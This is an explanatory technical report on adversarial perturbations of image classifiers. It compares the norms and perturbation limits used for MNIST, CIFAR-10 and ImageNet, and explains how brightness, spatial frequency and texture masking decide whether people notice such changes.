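# Perturbation size and human visibility in adversarial images, from handwritten digits to colour photographs

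## Adversarial examples, the image datasets and three meanings of "visible"

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, gets it wrong. The alteration is usually small because researchers set a numerical limit on how far the pixels may change, hoping that a person won't notice. Whether a person does notice depends a great deal on the picture, and a change of the same numerical size can be obvious in one image and invisible in another. The customary limit for images of handwritten digits is about ten times the one for small colour photographs.

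The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that a neural network labelled correctly and added a faint pattern computed for each one. They found that this could make the network assign almost any label they chose. In one set of examples, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

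Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write the definition as three conditions. Let x be the original image, c its correct class, x′ the altered image, F the classifier and D some measure of the distance between two images. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

F(x) = c, F(x′) ≠ c, and D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

For an altered image to count as an adversarial example, the classifier must label the original correctly, since otherwise no attack would be needed, and label the altered version incorrectly. The distance D between the two images must also be no more than ε, the perturbation limit. The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the images. To measure D, researchers mostly use the L0, L2 or L∞ norm, each of which reduces the perturbation to a single number.

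The usual illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) raised or lowered the photograph's pixel values by 0.007, and the network GoogLeNet, which had labelled the original correctly, labelled the altered version a gibbon. On GoogLeNet's internal number scale, 0.007 is about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues describe the change as even smaller, too small for a standard PNG file to store. They add that people find no meaningful structure in the pattern when they look at a magnified copy.

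An attack finds such a pattern from the classifier's gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the classifier's error. Goodfellow and colleagues' method moves every value by ε in that direction in a single step. Later attacks take many smaller steps and bring any change that exceeds the limit back within it. The result often looks like fine-grained noise to a person, but Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that blurring a perturbation often reveals broader patterns too.

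Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. The developer attacks the classifier throughout its training and trains it to label the perturbed images correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here L is the classifier's error on an image x with correct label y, θ is the classifier's adjustable parameters, E is the average over images, and S is the set of perturbations δ that the attacker may use. The inner part searches S for the perturbation that causes the largest error, and the outer part searches for parameters that keep that error small.

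The method helps. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form of it on handwritten digits, the network's error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But the resistance tends to hold only for changes in S. Kurakin and colleagues warn that a classifier hardened against small changes to any pixel may still fail on large changes to the background, even when a person could easily classify the picture. The choice of S therefore matters a good deal, and Mądry and colleagues say they want it to capture perceptual similarity, which depends on how people see images.

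### The pictures themselves

A digital image is a grid of numbers. An 8-bit file stores each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A limit of 16 on the first scale is therefore 16/255, or about 0.063, on the second, and the smallest step a file can record is 1/255, or about 0.004. Many papers use one of these two scales, but some use another. The panda's 0.007, for example, would be nearly two steps on the 0-to-1 scale rather than one. From here on, this report uses the 0-to-1 scale unless it gives another beside the number.

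Three datasets supply most of the images in this field.

| Dataset | Subject | Pixels | Channels | Numbers per image | Width at 96 pixels per inch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | a handwritten digit | 28 × 28 | 1 (grey) | 784 | 7 mm |
| CIFAR-10 | one of ten kinds of object | 32 × 32 | 3 (red, green, blue) | 3,072 | 8 mm |
| ImageNet, common crop | one of 1,000 kinds of object | 224 × 224 | 3 | 150,528 | 59 mm |
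| ImageNet, larger input | the same | 299 × 299 | 3 | 268,203 | 79 mm |

MNIST holds 70,000 digits handwritten by US Census Bureau employees and high-school students. The originals were pure black and white. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *The MNIST Database* that the digits were shrunk to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, which softened the strokes' edges into greys, and then placed with their centre of mass at the middle of a larger frame.

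In MNIST files, a pixel value of 0 means background and 255 means full stroke. Most of each image is background and therefore perfectly uniform, and Goodfellow and colleagues remark that each pixel is essentially "ink" or "no ink".

CIFAR-10, unlike MNIST, consists of colour photographs. Krizhevsky, who made the dataset with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, lists 60,000 images in ten equal classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. They come from a larger collection of tiny images from the internet. The photographs include lighting, fur and foliage, but they are so small that a dog's face may take up a few dozen pixels. At their native size, images from both datasets are smaller than a fingernail on an ordinary screen, so Sharif and colleagues also showed their participants copies at two and four times the size.

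ImageNet comes closest to what people mean by a photograph. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe pictures from Flickr and other search engines, each with one of 1,000 labels. The pictures vary a lot in size, and *Understanding the impact of image and input resolution on deep digital pathology* (2022) gives an average of 472 pixels wide and 405 high. Classifiers take inputs of a fixed size, so the standard preparation, described in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), resizes the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and crops a 224 by 224 square from the middle. Other networks take larger inputs. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, resized their photographs to 299 by 299 for the network Inception V3.

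### Why it matters what people see

The third condition of the definition exists because of people, although none of the three conditions mentions them. Part of the reason is practical. Sen and colleagues observe that requiring small changes assumes an inspector who removes suspicious inputs before they reach the classifier. Sharif and colleagues give the example of a traveller in disguise at an airport. If a guard spots the disguise, it hardly matters that the face-recognition system missed it.

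A classifier that changes its answer has made an error only if the correct answer stayed the same. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that a small perturbation cannot change what an image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) make this assumption explicit in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They imagine a labelling oracle O, in practice a group of people, that gives every image its true label or declares it unreadable. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is then any image x′ made by an attacker for which the classifier's answer F(x′) differs from O(x′). Asking people to label every altered image is slow and expensive, so researchers instead assume that O(x′) = O(x) whenever the perturbation is no larger than a limit ε. If ε is too large, the perturbation can change the true label, and a classifier that keeps its original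 answer may be wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial examples must be imperceptible. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) describes how the term first referred to imperceptible changes and later came to cover any input that an attacker designs to make a model err. The paper uses the older meaning. Elsayed and colleagues prefer the broader one because, if adversarial examples had to be imperceptible, nobody could make one for a human, since changing what a person calls a picture means changing what that person perceives.

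*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) also uses the wide definition, and gives an example in which visibility does not matter. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but the viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a thick border as long as they can follow the fight. The narrow definition remains the common one in research, however, and *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) still describes the classical work as placing a small upper bound on the perturbation.

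### Three tests that an image can pass or fail

"Imperceptible" can mean at least three things, and studies that use the word do not always test the same one.

In the strictest test, a person views the altered image beside its original and looks for any difference. Gilmer and colleagues call a change "indistinguishable" if the person sees none. Any difference the person sees counts, even if it is not ugly or suspicious.

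In a second test, a person sees one image without the original and judges whether someone has tampered with it, which is closer to the position of a real inspector. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked people this about photographs of birds. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, define a numerical criterion. People rate how modified each image seems, and the average rating for altered images may differ from the average for untouched ones by at most a tolerance Δ, set at 0.2. The untouched images come from the dataset itself, which matters for ImageNet because many of its originals have low resolution and uneven lighting and might look a little odd even before alteration.

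In the remaining test, people only name what the picture shows. If they name the same digit or object in both versions, the label has not changed, however distorted the altered version looks. This is the test needed to check the assumption about the oracle. Sharif and colleagues ran it by showing original and altered images to separate groups of people and comparing the labels they chose.

An image that nobody can tell from its original will normally pass all three tests, but other images can pass one test and fail another. For an experiment on human vision, Elsayed and colleagues perturbed photographs of cats, dogs and other familiar objects by 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 0.125 on a 0-to-1 scale. They chose that size so that people would notice the perturbation but, given enough time, still name the same object. These photographs fail the side-by-side test and pass the label test.

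The tests give a different set of results for a slightly rotated photograph. Sharif and colleagues reproduce a CIFAR-10 image of a dog that a classifier labels a cat after the image is rotated and shifted slightly. A person comparing the two versions can find the tilt, but the altered image on its own looks like an ordinary photograph of a dog. At least 3,010 of its 3,072 pixel values have changed.

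Changing a few pixels can change which digit a person sees. Tramèr and colleagues show an MNIST 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 of its 784 pixels change. A person who never saw the original might read a 5 and have no reason to suspect tampering, so the image could pass the test for tampering but fail the test for an unchanged label. A digit under heavy noise has the opposite result, because it looks damaged but people can still read it correctly. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports that people named about 90% of its altered digits correctly as long as the attack had changed no more than about a seventh of the image.

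### The just-noticeable difference

For the side-by-side test, psychologists use a unit called the just-noticeable difference, or JND. ASA Standards' *differential threshold* entry defines it as the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can correctly tell from a reference in a specified fraction of trials. The textbook entry *Just noticeable difference* sets the fraction at one half. For simple quantities such as brightness, the JND grows roughly in proportion to the starting level, a relation called Weber's law.

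An image has thousands of values that can change at once, so the experimenter first has to fix a direction, a particular pattern of changes v. Sen and colleagues then show the observer x + a·v, where x is the original image, and increase a until the observer reports a difference from x. That value of a gives the just-noticeable difference (JND) for that pattern, picture and observer. Another pattern on the same picture may have quite a different JND.

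With the threshold at one half, people still notice a perturbation just under the JND in nearly half of the trials, so such a perturbation is not necessarily invisible. The JND also does not determine the results of the other two tests. Sen and colleagues point out that in a photograph of normal size, people notice small changes well before they would give the picture a different name. An inspector who has never seen the original may let through a change several times larger than the JND.

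## How perturbation size is measured and what limits each dataset uses

A perturbation limit of 0.3 can allow very different amounts of change, depending on the norm and on the scale of the pixel values. The usual norms belong to one family. Write the perturbation as a list v₁, v₂, …, v_d, with one entry for each number in the image, so that d is 784 for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give its Lp norm as

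‖v‖_p = ( |v₁|^p + |v₂|^p + … + |v_d|^p )^(1/p).

For p = 2, the Lp norm is the ordinary Euclidean length. As p increases, the largest entry makes up a growing share of the sum, and in the limit the formula gives the L∞ norm, which is the largest |vᵢ|. The L0 norm is defined separately, by convention, as the number of nonzero entries.

L0 is ambiguous for colour images. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once, however many of its three channels change, because they see little sense in an attacker who can alter one colour plane but not another. The attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* counts each channel separately. The same altered photograph can therefore have an L0 norm three times as large when channels are counted separately.

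### What the norms leave out

All three norms depend only on the absolute size of each change, so a change of 0.05 counts the same on a plain white wall as on a lawn. Gathering scattered changes into one patch over an animal's eye would leave the norms the same. So would raising half the pixels in a block and lowering the other half, instead of raising them all by the same amount, although the first produces fine grain and the second a pale patch. A change in the blue channel also counts as much as an equal change in the green.

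Sen and colleagues compare the norms using a simple case in which s values each change by the same amount a. The Lp norm is then a·s^(1/p), so the L2 norm is a√s and the L∞ norm is a, while L0 is s. An L2 norm of 1 can therefore come from one value that changes by 1, 100 values that each change by 0.1, or 10,000 values that each change by 0.01. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the single change would be a coloured dot, and the 10,000 changes would be a faint alteration to about 7% of the image's values.

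The choice of norm also affects what an attack's perturbations look like. Suppose the classifier's error rises in proportion to the change in each value i, at a rate gᵢ. An L∞ limit applies to each value separately, so the attack does best by changing every value by the maximum, ε, which alters the picture faintly everywhere. Under an L2 limit, the best perturbation is proportional to g, which gives diffuse noise that is stronger where the classifier is more sensitive. An L0 limit restricts only the number of changes, so the attack changes the few most influential pixels as much as possible, producing a scatter of strong dots.

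Goodfellow and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why faint changes work. If the average rate is m, changing each of the d values by ε has a total effect of ε·m·d. This total grows with the number of pixels, while the L∞ norm stays at ε.

Carlini and Wagner judged the L0 versions of their altered digits visibly different from the originals, but nearly all of the L2 versions and most of the L∞ versions looked the same to them. On CIFAR-10, they could not see the L2 or L∞ changes in any of the pictures they printed. These were their own impressions of small printed images, and they add that no distance metric perfectly measures similarity as humans perceive it. Sen and colleagues later tested the norms on people.

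A norm limits the size of a perturbation but not its form, so two attacks with the same limit can reduce accuracy by very different amounts. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, compared two single-step attacks on MNIST. One changed every pixel value by ε. The other scaled the gradient so that only the most sensitive value changed by the full ε and the rest changed less. Both stay within the same L∞ limit, but an undefended network lost 23 percentage points of accuracy under the uniform attack and about 6 under the scaled one.

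Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, found similar freedom in how changes can be spread under a limit on the L1 norm, the sum of all the absolute changes. Attacks under this limit tend to concentrate on a few values. When the researchers also capped the change to any single value at 32/255 or lower, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset. The median size of the largest change fell by 80%, and the perturbations spread over nearly three times as many values. A few bright specks and a broad faint pattern can thus have the same L1 norm and both fool the classifier.

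### Converting one norm into another

Suppose that a perturbation uses its whole L∞ limit, so that every value moves up or down by exactly ε. The sum of squares is then d·ε², and

L2 = ε√d.

For MNIST at the usual limit of 0.3, this gives an L2 size of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. A CIFAR-10 photograph at 8/255 gives 1.74, and a 224 by 224 colour photograph at 4/255 gives 6.1. Each value in the larger photograph moves only half as far as in the CIFAR-10 one, but the L2 size is about three and a half times as large because there are 49 times as many values.

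Dividing L2 by √d removes this effect. The result is the root-mean-square change, a kind of average change per value, and in these examples it is just ε. Engineers often express it as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which for pixel values from 0 to 1 is

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(√d / L2), in decibels (dB).

A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and 20 dB corresponds to a factor of ten.

| Images and L∞ limit | Numbers per image | L2 if every value moves by ε | Change per value | PSNR |
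|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 784 | 8.4 | 0.300 | 10.5 dB |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.031 | 30.1 dB |
| ImageNet at 224 × 224, 4/255 | 150,528 | 6.1 | 0.016 | 36.1 dB |

The limits for digits and small photographs differ by a factor of 9.6 per value, or nearly 20 dB. PSNR makes the datasets comparable only in the size of the perturbation. It is calculated from the L2 norm, so it too doesn't account for where the changes are or what the picture shows.

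The L2 figures in the table are upper limits. Most of an MNIST image is background at 0, and an attack can't lower a pixel that is already at 0. If this left half of the pixels unchanged, the L2 norm would fall from 8.4 to 5.9.

Researchers also set limits directly in L2. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) tested networks whose developers claimed robustness up to an L2 of 1.5 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST limit is three times the CIFAR-10 limit, but it allows six times as much change per value (0.054 compared with 0.009).

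Each kind of limit allows perturbations that the other forbids. An L2 perturbation of 1.5, spread evenly over a digit image, changes each pixel by less than a fifth of what the L∞ limit of 0.3 allows. The same 1.5 can also turn two pixels from black to white and a third to mid-grey, which the L∞ limit rules out. Mądry and colleagues attacked their digit network with L2 perturbations as large as 4.5 and noted that some of the resulting images could confuse even a person. An L2 of 4.5 is enough to flip 20 pixels between black and white, and Tramèr and colleagues' example of a 3 turned into a 5 needed only 20 changed pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.3 gives an L2 nearly twice as large without flipping any of them.

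### Scales and rounding

Several common networks take pixel values from −1 to 1. Converting to this range from 0 to 1 doubles every difference, so 8/255 becomes 16/255, or 0.063. Someone who copies 8/255 into code written for the wider range allows only half the intended change. On this scale, one step of an 8-bit file is 2/255, or about 0.008, which would explain how the panda's 0.007 could be about one step rather than two.

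Other ways of preparing the images make perturbation sizes harder to convert. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1 after rescaling the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so their 0.1 is a fifth of a standard deviation rather than a tenth of the range from black to white. Mądry and colleagues give their MNIST limit as 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale and their CIFAR-10 limit as 8 on a 0-to-255 scale. On the 0-to-1 scale, the CIFAR-10 limit is about 0.03, roughly a tenth of the MNIST limit.

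Rounding can push a small perturbation over its limit or make the attack fail. An attack usually treats pixel values as continuous, but an image file stores only whole steps of 1/255. A limit of 8/255 is exactly eight steps, but 0.03 is 7.65 steps, so a perturbation of that size rounds to eight and exceeds the limit. Carlini and Wagner report that rounding hardly matters at ε = 0.1, which is about 25 steps. Their own perturbations were much smaller, and rounding could make the attack fail. When it did, they searched nearby whole-number images, changing one value at a time, and always recovered a successful attack.

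Goodfellow and colleagues treat the image file's precision as a natural minimum for ε. The file discards any difference smaller than one step between pixel values, so a classifier shouldn't respond to it. Carlini and Wagner came very close to that minimum on ImageNet, where they could change a photograph's label by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel value. They describe the change as impossible to see.

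### Where the customary limits came from

The earliest work set no limit on perturbation size. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest L2 perturbation that produced a chosen wrong label and reported its size as a root-mean-square change per value. The average ranged from 0.058 to 0.14 across six classifiers trained on MNIST, and was 0.0065 for AlexNet on 64 ImageNet photographs. The change per value was therefore about 9 to 21 times larger for digits than for photographs. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) repeated the measurement with a small digit network and a different ImageNet network, VGG16, and found 0.089 for digits and 0.0107 for photographs, a factor of about eight.

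Goodfellow and colleagues introduced fixed limits with their single-step attack, which requires ε to be set in advance. They used 0.25 for MNIST, 0.1 for their processed CIFAR-10 images and 0.007 for the ImageNet panda. They justified the large MNIST value on the grounds that the dataset's pixels are nearly binary. The other two values are on different scales, so the three are not directly comparable. At these settings, a simple classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, and a stronger network misclassified 87% of the altered CIFAR-10 images.

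The standard limits, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, come from Mądry and colleagues' work on adversarial training. Their attack on digits took 40 steps of 0.01, and their training attack on photographs took seven steps of 2/255. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their adversarially trained networks kept 89.3% accuracy on digits and 45.8% on photographs. They did not derive either limit from a test on people. They published both networks and invited others to break them, so everyone who tried used the same two limits.

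The limit for digits may reflect what training could achieve as well as what people can read. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an attempt to retrain the digit network at ten limits from 0.1 to 1.0, which failed at every limit above 0.3. The paper describes this as understandable, since distortion of that size is clearly perceptible. Mądry and colleagues' own network also lost accuracy sharply at perturbations slightly above 0.3. A limit above 0.5 would be unworkable anyway, because an attacker who can change each pixel by that much can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier can label.

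Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks, and 27 of them measured perturbations with pixel norms. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception, half used it because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no justification.

### How much change a classifier needs

Carlini and Wagner compared digits and photographs using stronger attacks. They trained two networks of similar design, one on MNIST with 99.5% accuracy and one on CIFAR-10 with 80%. For each of the first 1,000 test images, they searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce a particular wrong label, and the attacks always succeeded. The means below are for randomly chosen wrong labels, and the per-value row shows their L2 figures divided by √d.

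| Norm | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 13 | 1.2 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 0.33 | 5.3 |
| L2, per value | 0.063 | 0.006 | 11 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.013 | 12 |

Attacks that limit only the number of pixels changed, and not how much each one changes, need to alter about as many pixels in digits as in photographs. The roughly tenfold gap appears only when size is measured by how far each value moves. The choice of wrong label affects the size much less than the dataset does. Even when Carlini and Wagner used the easiest wrong label for each digit and the hardest for each photograph, the digits needed an L∞ change about seven times as large (0.13 against 0.019).

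The pattern continues on ImageNet after adjusting for image size. Carlini and Wagner's mean L2 on ImageNet was 0.96, nearly three times the CIFAR-10 figure but about a third as large per value. They warn against comparing raw results between models for this reason. Their L0 attack changed an average of 410 pixels per photograph and 16 per digit, but the photographs had 114 times as many pixels, so a smaller share of their pixels changed.

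*Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) tests an attack that minimises L2 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of small colour photographs of house numbers. The largest change averaged 0.27 on MNIST and 0.04 on both SVHN and CIFAR-10. Since SVHN also shows digits, this suggests that the larger changes on MNIST have more to do with its black-and-white format than with its subject, though the comparison rests on one ordinary network for each dataset.

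All of these numbers measure how much change it takes to fool a classifier, not how much a person will tolerate. The two are easy to confuse, especially since the ratio of 12 in Carlini and Wagner's L∞ results is so close to the ratio of 9.6 between the customary limits. But the change needed to fool a classifier depends on how it was trained, which has no effect on what a person sees. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiment, stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights in the classifier) raised the required distortion for a linear classifier from 0.062 to 0.14 on the same digits. Adversarial training has a much larger effect. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that an ordinary MNIST network fell from 92% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.03 to about 2% at 0.11, whereas Mądry and colleagues' network was still nearly 90% accurate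 at 0.3.

A larger, more visible perturbation can also reduce a classifier's accuracy less than a smaller one. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits and describe the results as hardly readable, but a classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Their adversarial perturbations, at about 0.06 per value, were hard to see and reduced accuracy to zero.

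The type of attack affects what the published pictures show. Pintor and colleagues distinguish attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation from attacks that cause as much error as they can within a fixed limit. Carlini and Wagner's attacks are the first type, and their altered digits had an average L∞ change of 0.16. A fixed-limit attack at 0.3 may change every pixel by the full 0.3, even when a change of 0.1 would have fooled the network. The nearly unchanged digits in Carlini and Wagner's figures are therefore poor evidence of how a digit looks at 0.3.

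### Limits in current use

The limits for colour photographs have hardly changed. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks defences at 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues took these limits from earlier papers, assuming that perturbations within them should not change an image's true label. Their leaderboards don't include MNIST. The CIFAR-10 example on RobustBench's project page still uses 8/255, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) calls that limit common for natural images, although it uses 4/255 for its own medical images. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) also gives 8/255 as its example of a fixed limit for adversarial training.

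Limits vary much more for small grey images. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) covers three datasets in MNIST's format of 28 by 28 grey pixels and trains its neural networks at a different limit for each: 8/255 for pictures of clothing, 16/255 for handwritten Japanese characters and 24/255 for digits. The limit for digits is 0.094, less than a third of Mądry and colleagues' value, and the limit for clothing is the same as the usual limit for CIFAR-10. So the tenfold gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 doesn't apply to small grey images in general.

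A small difference in the limit can also change which defence looks best. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object that benchmarks test at a single, arbitrary ε. They plot each network's accuracy against perturbation size, and these curves can cross, so a network that leads at one limit may trail at another. When they moved away from RobustBench's standard values, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking under L2, and all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two under L∞. They propose ranking defences by accuracy over the whole range of perturbation sizes. This avoids choosing one limit but does not show which sizes a person would notice.

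## How brightness, texture and colour decide whether a change is seen

A screen turns pixel values into light, and the eye responds mainly to differences in light between neighbouring areas, so whether a person notices a change depends on both the screen and the eye. The texture around the change also affects whether people see it.

### From pixel values to light

The light from a screen is roughly a power function of the pixel value, light = value^γ, with γ at about 2.2 on an ordinary screen. Wuerger, Ashraf and colleagues (2020), in *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*, fitted a model of this kind to the LCD panels in their experiments. The table shows how an increase of 8/255 in pixel value, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, changes the light when γ = 2.2, with full white as 100%.

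| Starting pixel value | Light before | Light after | Increase relative to the starting light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 21.8% | 24.9% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 79.3% | 85.5% | 8% |

The change adds about twelve times as much light to the pale pixel as to the dark one, but as a proportion of the starting light, it is ten times larger in the dark pixel. Weber's law implies that the proportional change matters more to a viewer. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* illustrates this with grey samples whose light increases in equal steps. On the darkest background, perceived brightness levels off as the light increases, so steps between dark samples look larger than those between pale ones.

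The table exaggerates how visible changes in dark areas are, though. A black LCD pixel still emits some light, about a thousandth as much as a white one on Wuerger and colleagues' panels, and the screen also reflects light from the room. The eye is also less sensitive to contrast in dim light. In Wuerger and colleagues' fitted curves, the faintest visible pattern has a contrast of about 2% on a background of 200 candelas per square metre, which an ordinary monitor can reach, and about 6% on one of 0.2. Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) add in *castleCSF* that surroundings of a different brightness reduce sensitivity further, partly through glare. Changes in a dark corner of a bright photograph may therefore be harder to see than their relative size suggests.

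### Fine grain and broad patches

The contrast of a striped pattern is the difference between its highest and lowest light levels, divided by their sum. Stripes that raise and lower mid-grey pixels by 8/255 have a contrast of about 14%, and stripes of 1/255 have about 1.7%. Legge and Foley (1980), in *Contrast masking in human vision*, found that three practised observers could detect broad, soft-edged stripes on a plain screen at a contrast of 0.3%, less than a fifth of the contrast of the 1/255 stripes. Even the smallest change that an 8-bit image file can store can therefore sometimes be visible. Wuerger and colleagues had to extend their 8-bit displays to an effective 10 bits to keep single 8-bit steps from showing up as bands.

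It also matters how wide the stripes are. Vision scientists measure this in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs that fit into one degree of the visual field, which is about the width of a little finger at arm's length. Wuerger and colleagues showed a small striped patch in one of four quadrants of a screen, and observers named the quadrant. Sensitivity, defined as one divided by the lowest visible contrast, was highest at 1 to 2 cycles per degree and fell for both finer and broader stripes. The researchers fitted the curve

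log₁₀ S = log₁₀ S_max − [ (log₁₀ f − log₁₀ f_max) / (0.5 · 2^b) ]².

Here S is the sensitivity at f cycles per degree, S_max is the highest sensitivity, f_max is the frequency where it occurs, and b sets the width of the curve. At 200 candelas per square metre, the fitted values are 50.9 for S_max, 1.62 for f_max and 0.95 for b.

On a screen with 96 pixels per inch, viewed from 60 cm, one degree of visual angle covers about 40 pixels. Noise that alternates from each pixel to the next therefore has 20 cycles per degree. Moving closer or enlarging the image spreads each cycle over a wider angle, which makes the noise visible at lower contrast.

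| How the viewer sees the image | Cycles per degree | Sensitivity | Lowest visible contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native size, from 60 cm | 20 | 2.7 | 37% |
| Native size, from 30 cm | 10 | 11 | 9% |
| Enlarged 4 times, from 60 cm | 5 | 28 | 4% |
| Enlarged 12 times, from 60 cm | 1.7 | 51 | 2% |

These thresholds are rough. The top two rows extend the curve beyond 6 cycles per degree, the highest frequency Wuerger and colleagues tested. Their patches were also small, whereas noise usually covers the whole image. Sensitivity rose when they enlarged the patches, so patch size probably explains part of the gap between their lowest threshold of 2% and Legge and Foley's 0.3%. Showing people a picture at four times its native size, as Sharif and colleagues did, could also make them about ten times as sensitive to pixel-level noise without changing the perturbation's pixel norms.

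This explains why fine grain and a pale patch can have the same norm and look so different. At native size, the eye is least sensitive to the grain and near its peak sensitivity for stripes 12 pixels wide. Kurakin and colleagues observed that blurring a perturbation often reveals broader patterns, which people may see even when they cannot see the grain. Very broad changes are also harder to see. At 0.5 cycles per degree, the curve gives about half of the peak sensitivity, so a gradual change in brightness across a large photograph can go unnoticed.

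Ashraf and colleagues combined 18 studies into one model of sensitivity. Besides stripe width, brightness and colour, the model includes the size of the pattern, how fast it flickers and how far it is from where the person is looking. Its average error is 3.59 decibels, or about a factor of 1.5 in contrast. Observers also differed by roughly a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 in most of the brightness studies that reported individual results. One person may therefore see a perturbation that another misses on the same screen.

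### How texture hides a change

Thresholds for patterns on a plain screen overstate how easily people see noise in photographs. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) looked through a few hundred altered ImageNet photographs and judged that evenly spread noise became visible at about 15/255, or 0.059. When an attack concentrated its changes on the main object, they could see the changes in almost all cases only once the largest reached about 100/255, although the average change per pixel was again about 15/255. They call these rough estimates that depend heavily on the image. Even so, 15/255 on mid-grey gives a contrast of about 26%, far above the thresholds for broad stripes. The fineness of the noise and contrast masking probably each account for part of this gap.

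Legge and Foley measured masking by adding faint stripes (the signal) to stronger ones (the masker). In each trial, an observer saw the masker in two 200-millisecond flashes and pressed a key to indicate which one also contained the signal. The signal became fainter after three correct answers and stronger after one mistake, so it settled at the contrast where observers were right 79% of the time. The signal's spatial frequency was always 2 cycles per degree, while the maskers ranged from 1 to 4 cycles per degree and from 0.05% to 51.2% in contrast.

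Once the masker's contrast C exceeded about 3%, the signal's threshold rose as C^0.62, so a tenfold increase in the masker's contrast raised the threshold about fourfold. Masking was strongest when both sets of stripes had the same width. For the strongest masker, Legge and Foley's fitted formula gives a threshold of 4.9%, about 17 times the threshold on a plain screen. The increase is about sixfold when the masker's stripes are twice as wide as the signal's and about eightfold when they are half as wide. Wilson, McFarlane and Phillips (1983) describe increases of up to 5 to 10 times in masking experiments.

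The exponent follows from how the eye's response levels off at high contrast. In Legge and Foley's model, a contrast of r produces a response

F = a₁ r^2.4 / (r² + a₂²),

where a₁ and a₂ are constants. When r is large, F grows approximately as r^0.4, and its slope shrinks as r^(−0.6). If a person needs a fixed increase in response to notice a change, the increase in contrast has to grow as r^0.6, close to the measured 0.62.

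Masking therefore works best when the perturbation is similar in scale to the texture around it. Fine noise on fur is hard to see, but fur does less to hide a broad pale patch. A threshold of 4.9% corresponds to a change of about 3/255 on mid-grey, so even the strongest masker in the experiment would not have hidden matching stripes of 8/255 from a practised observer looking for them.

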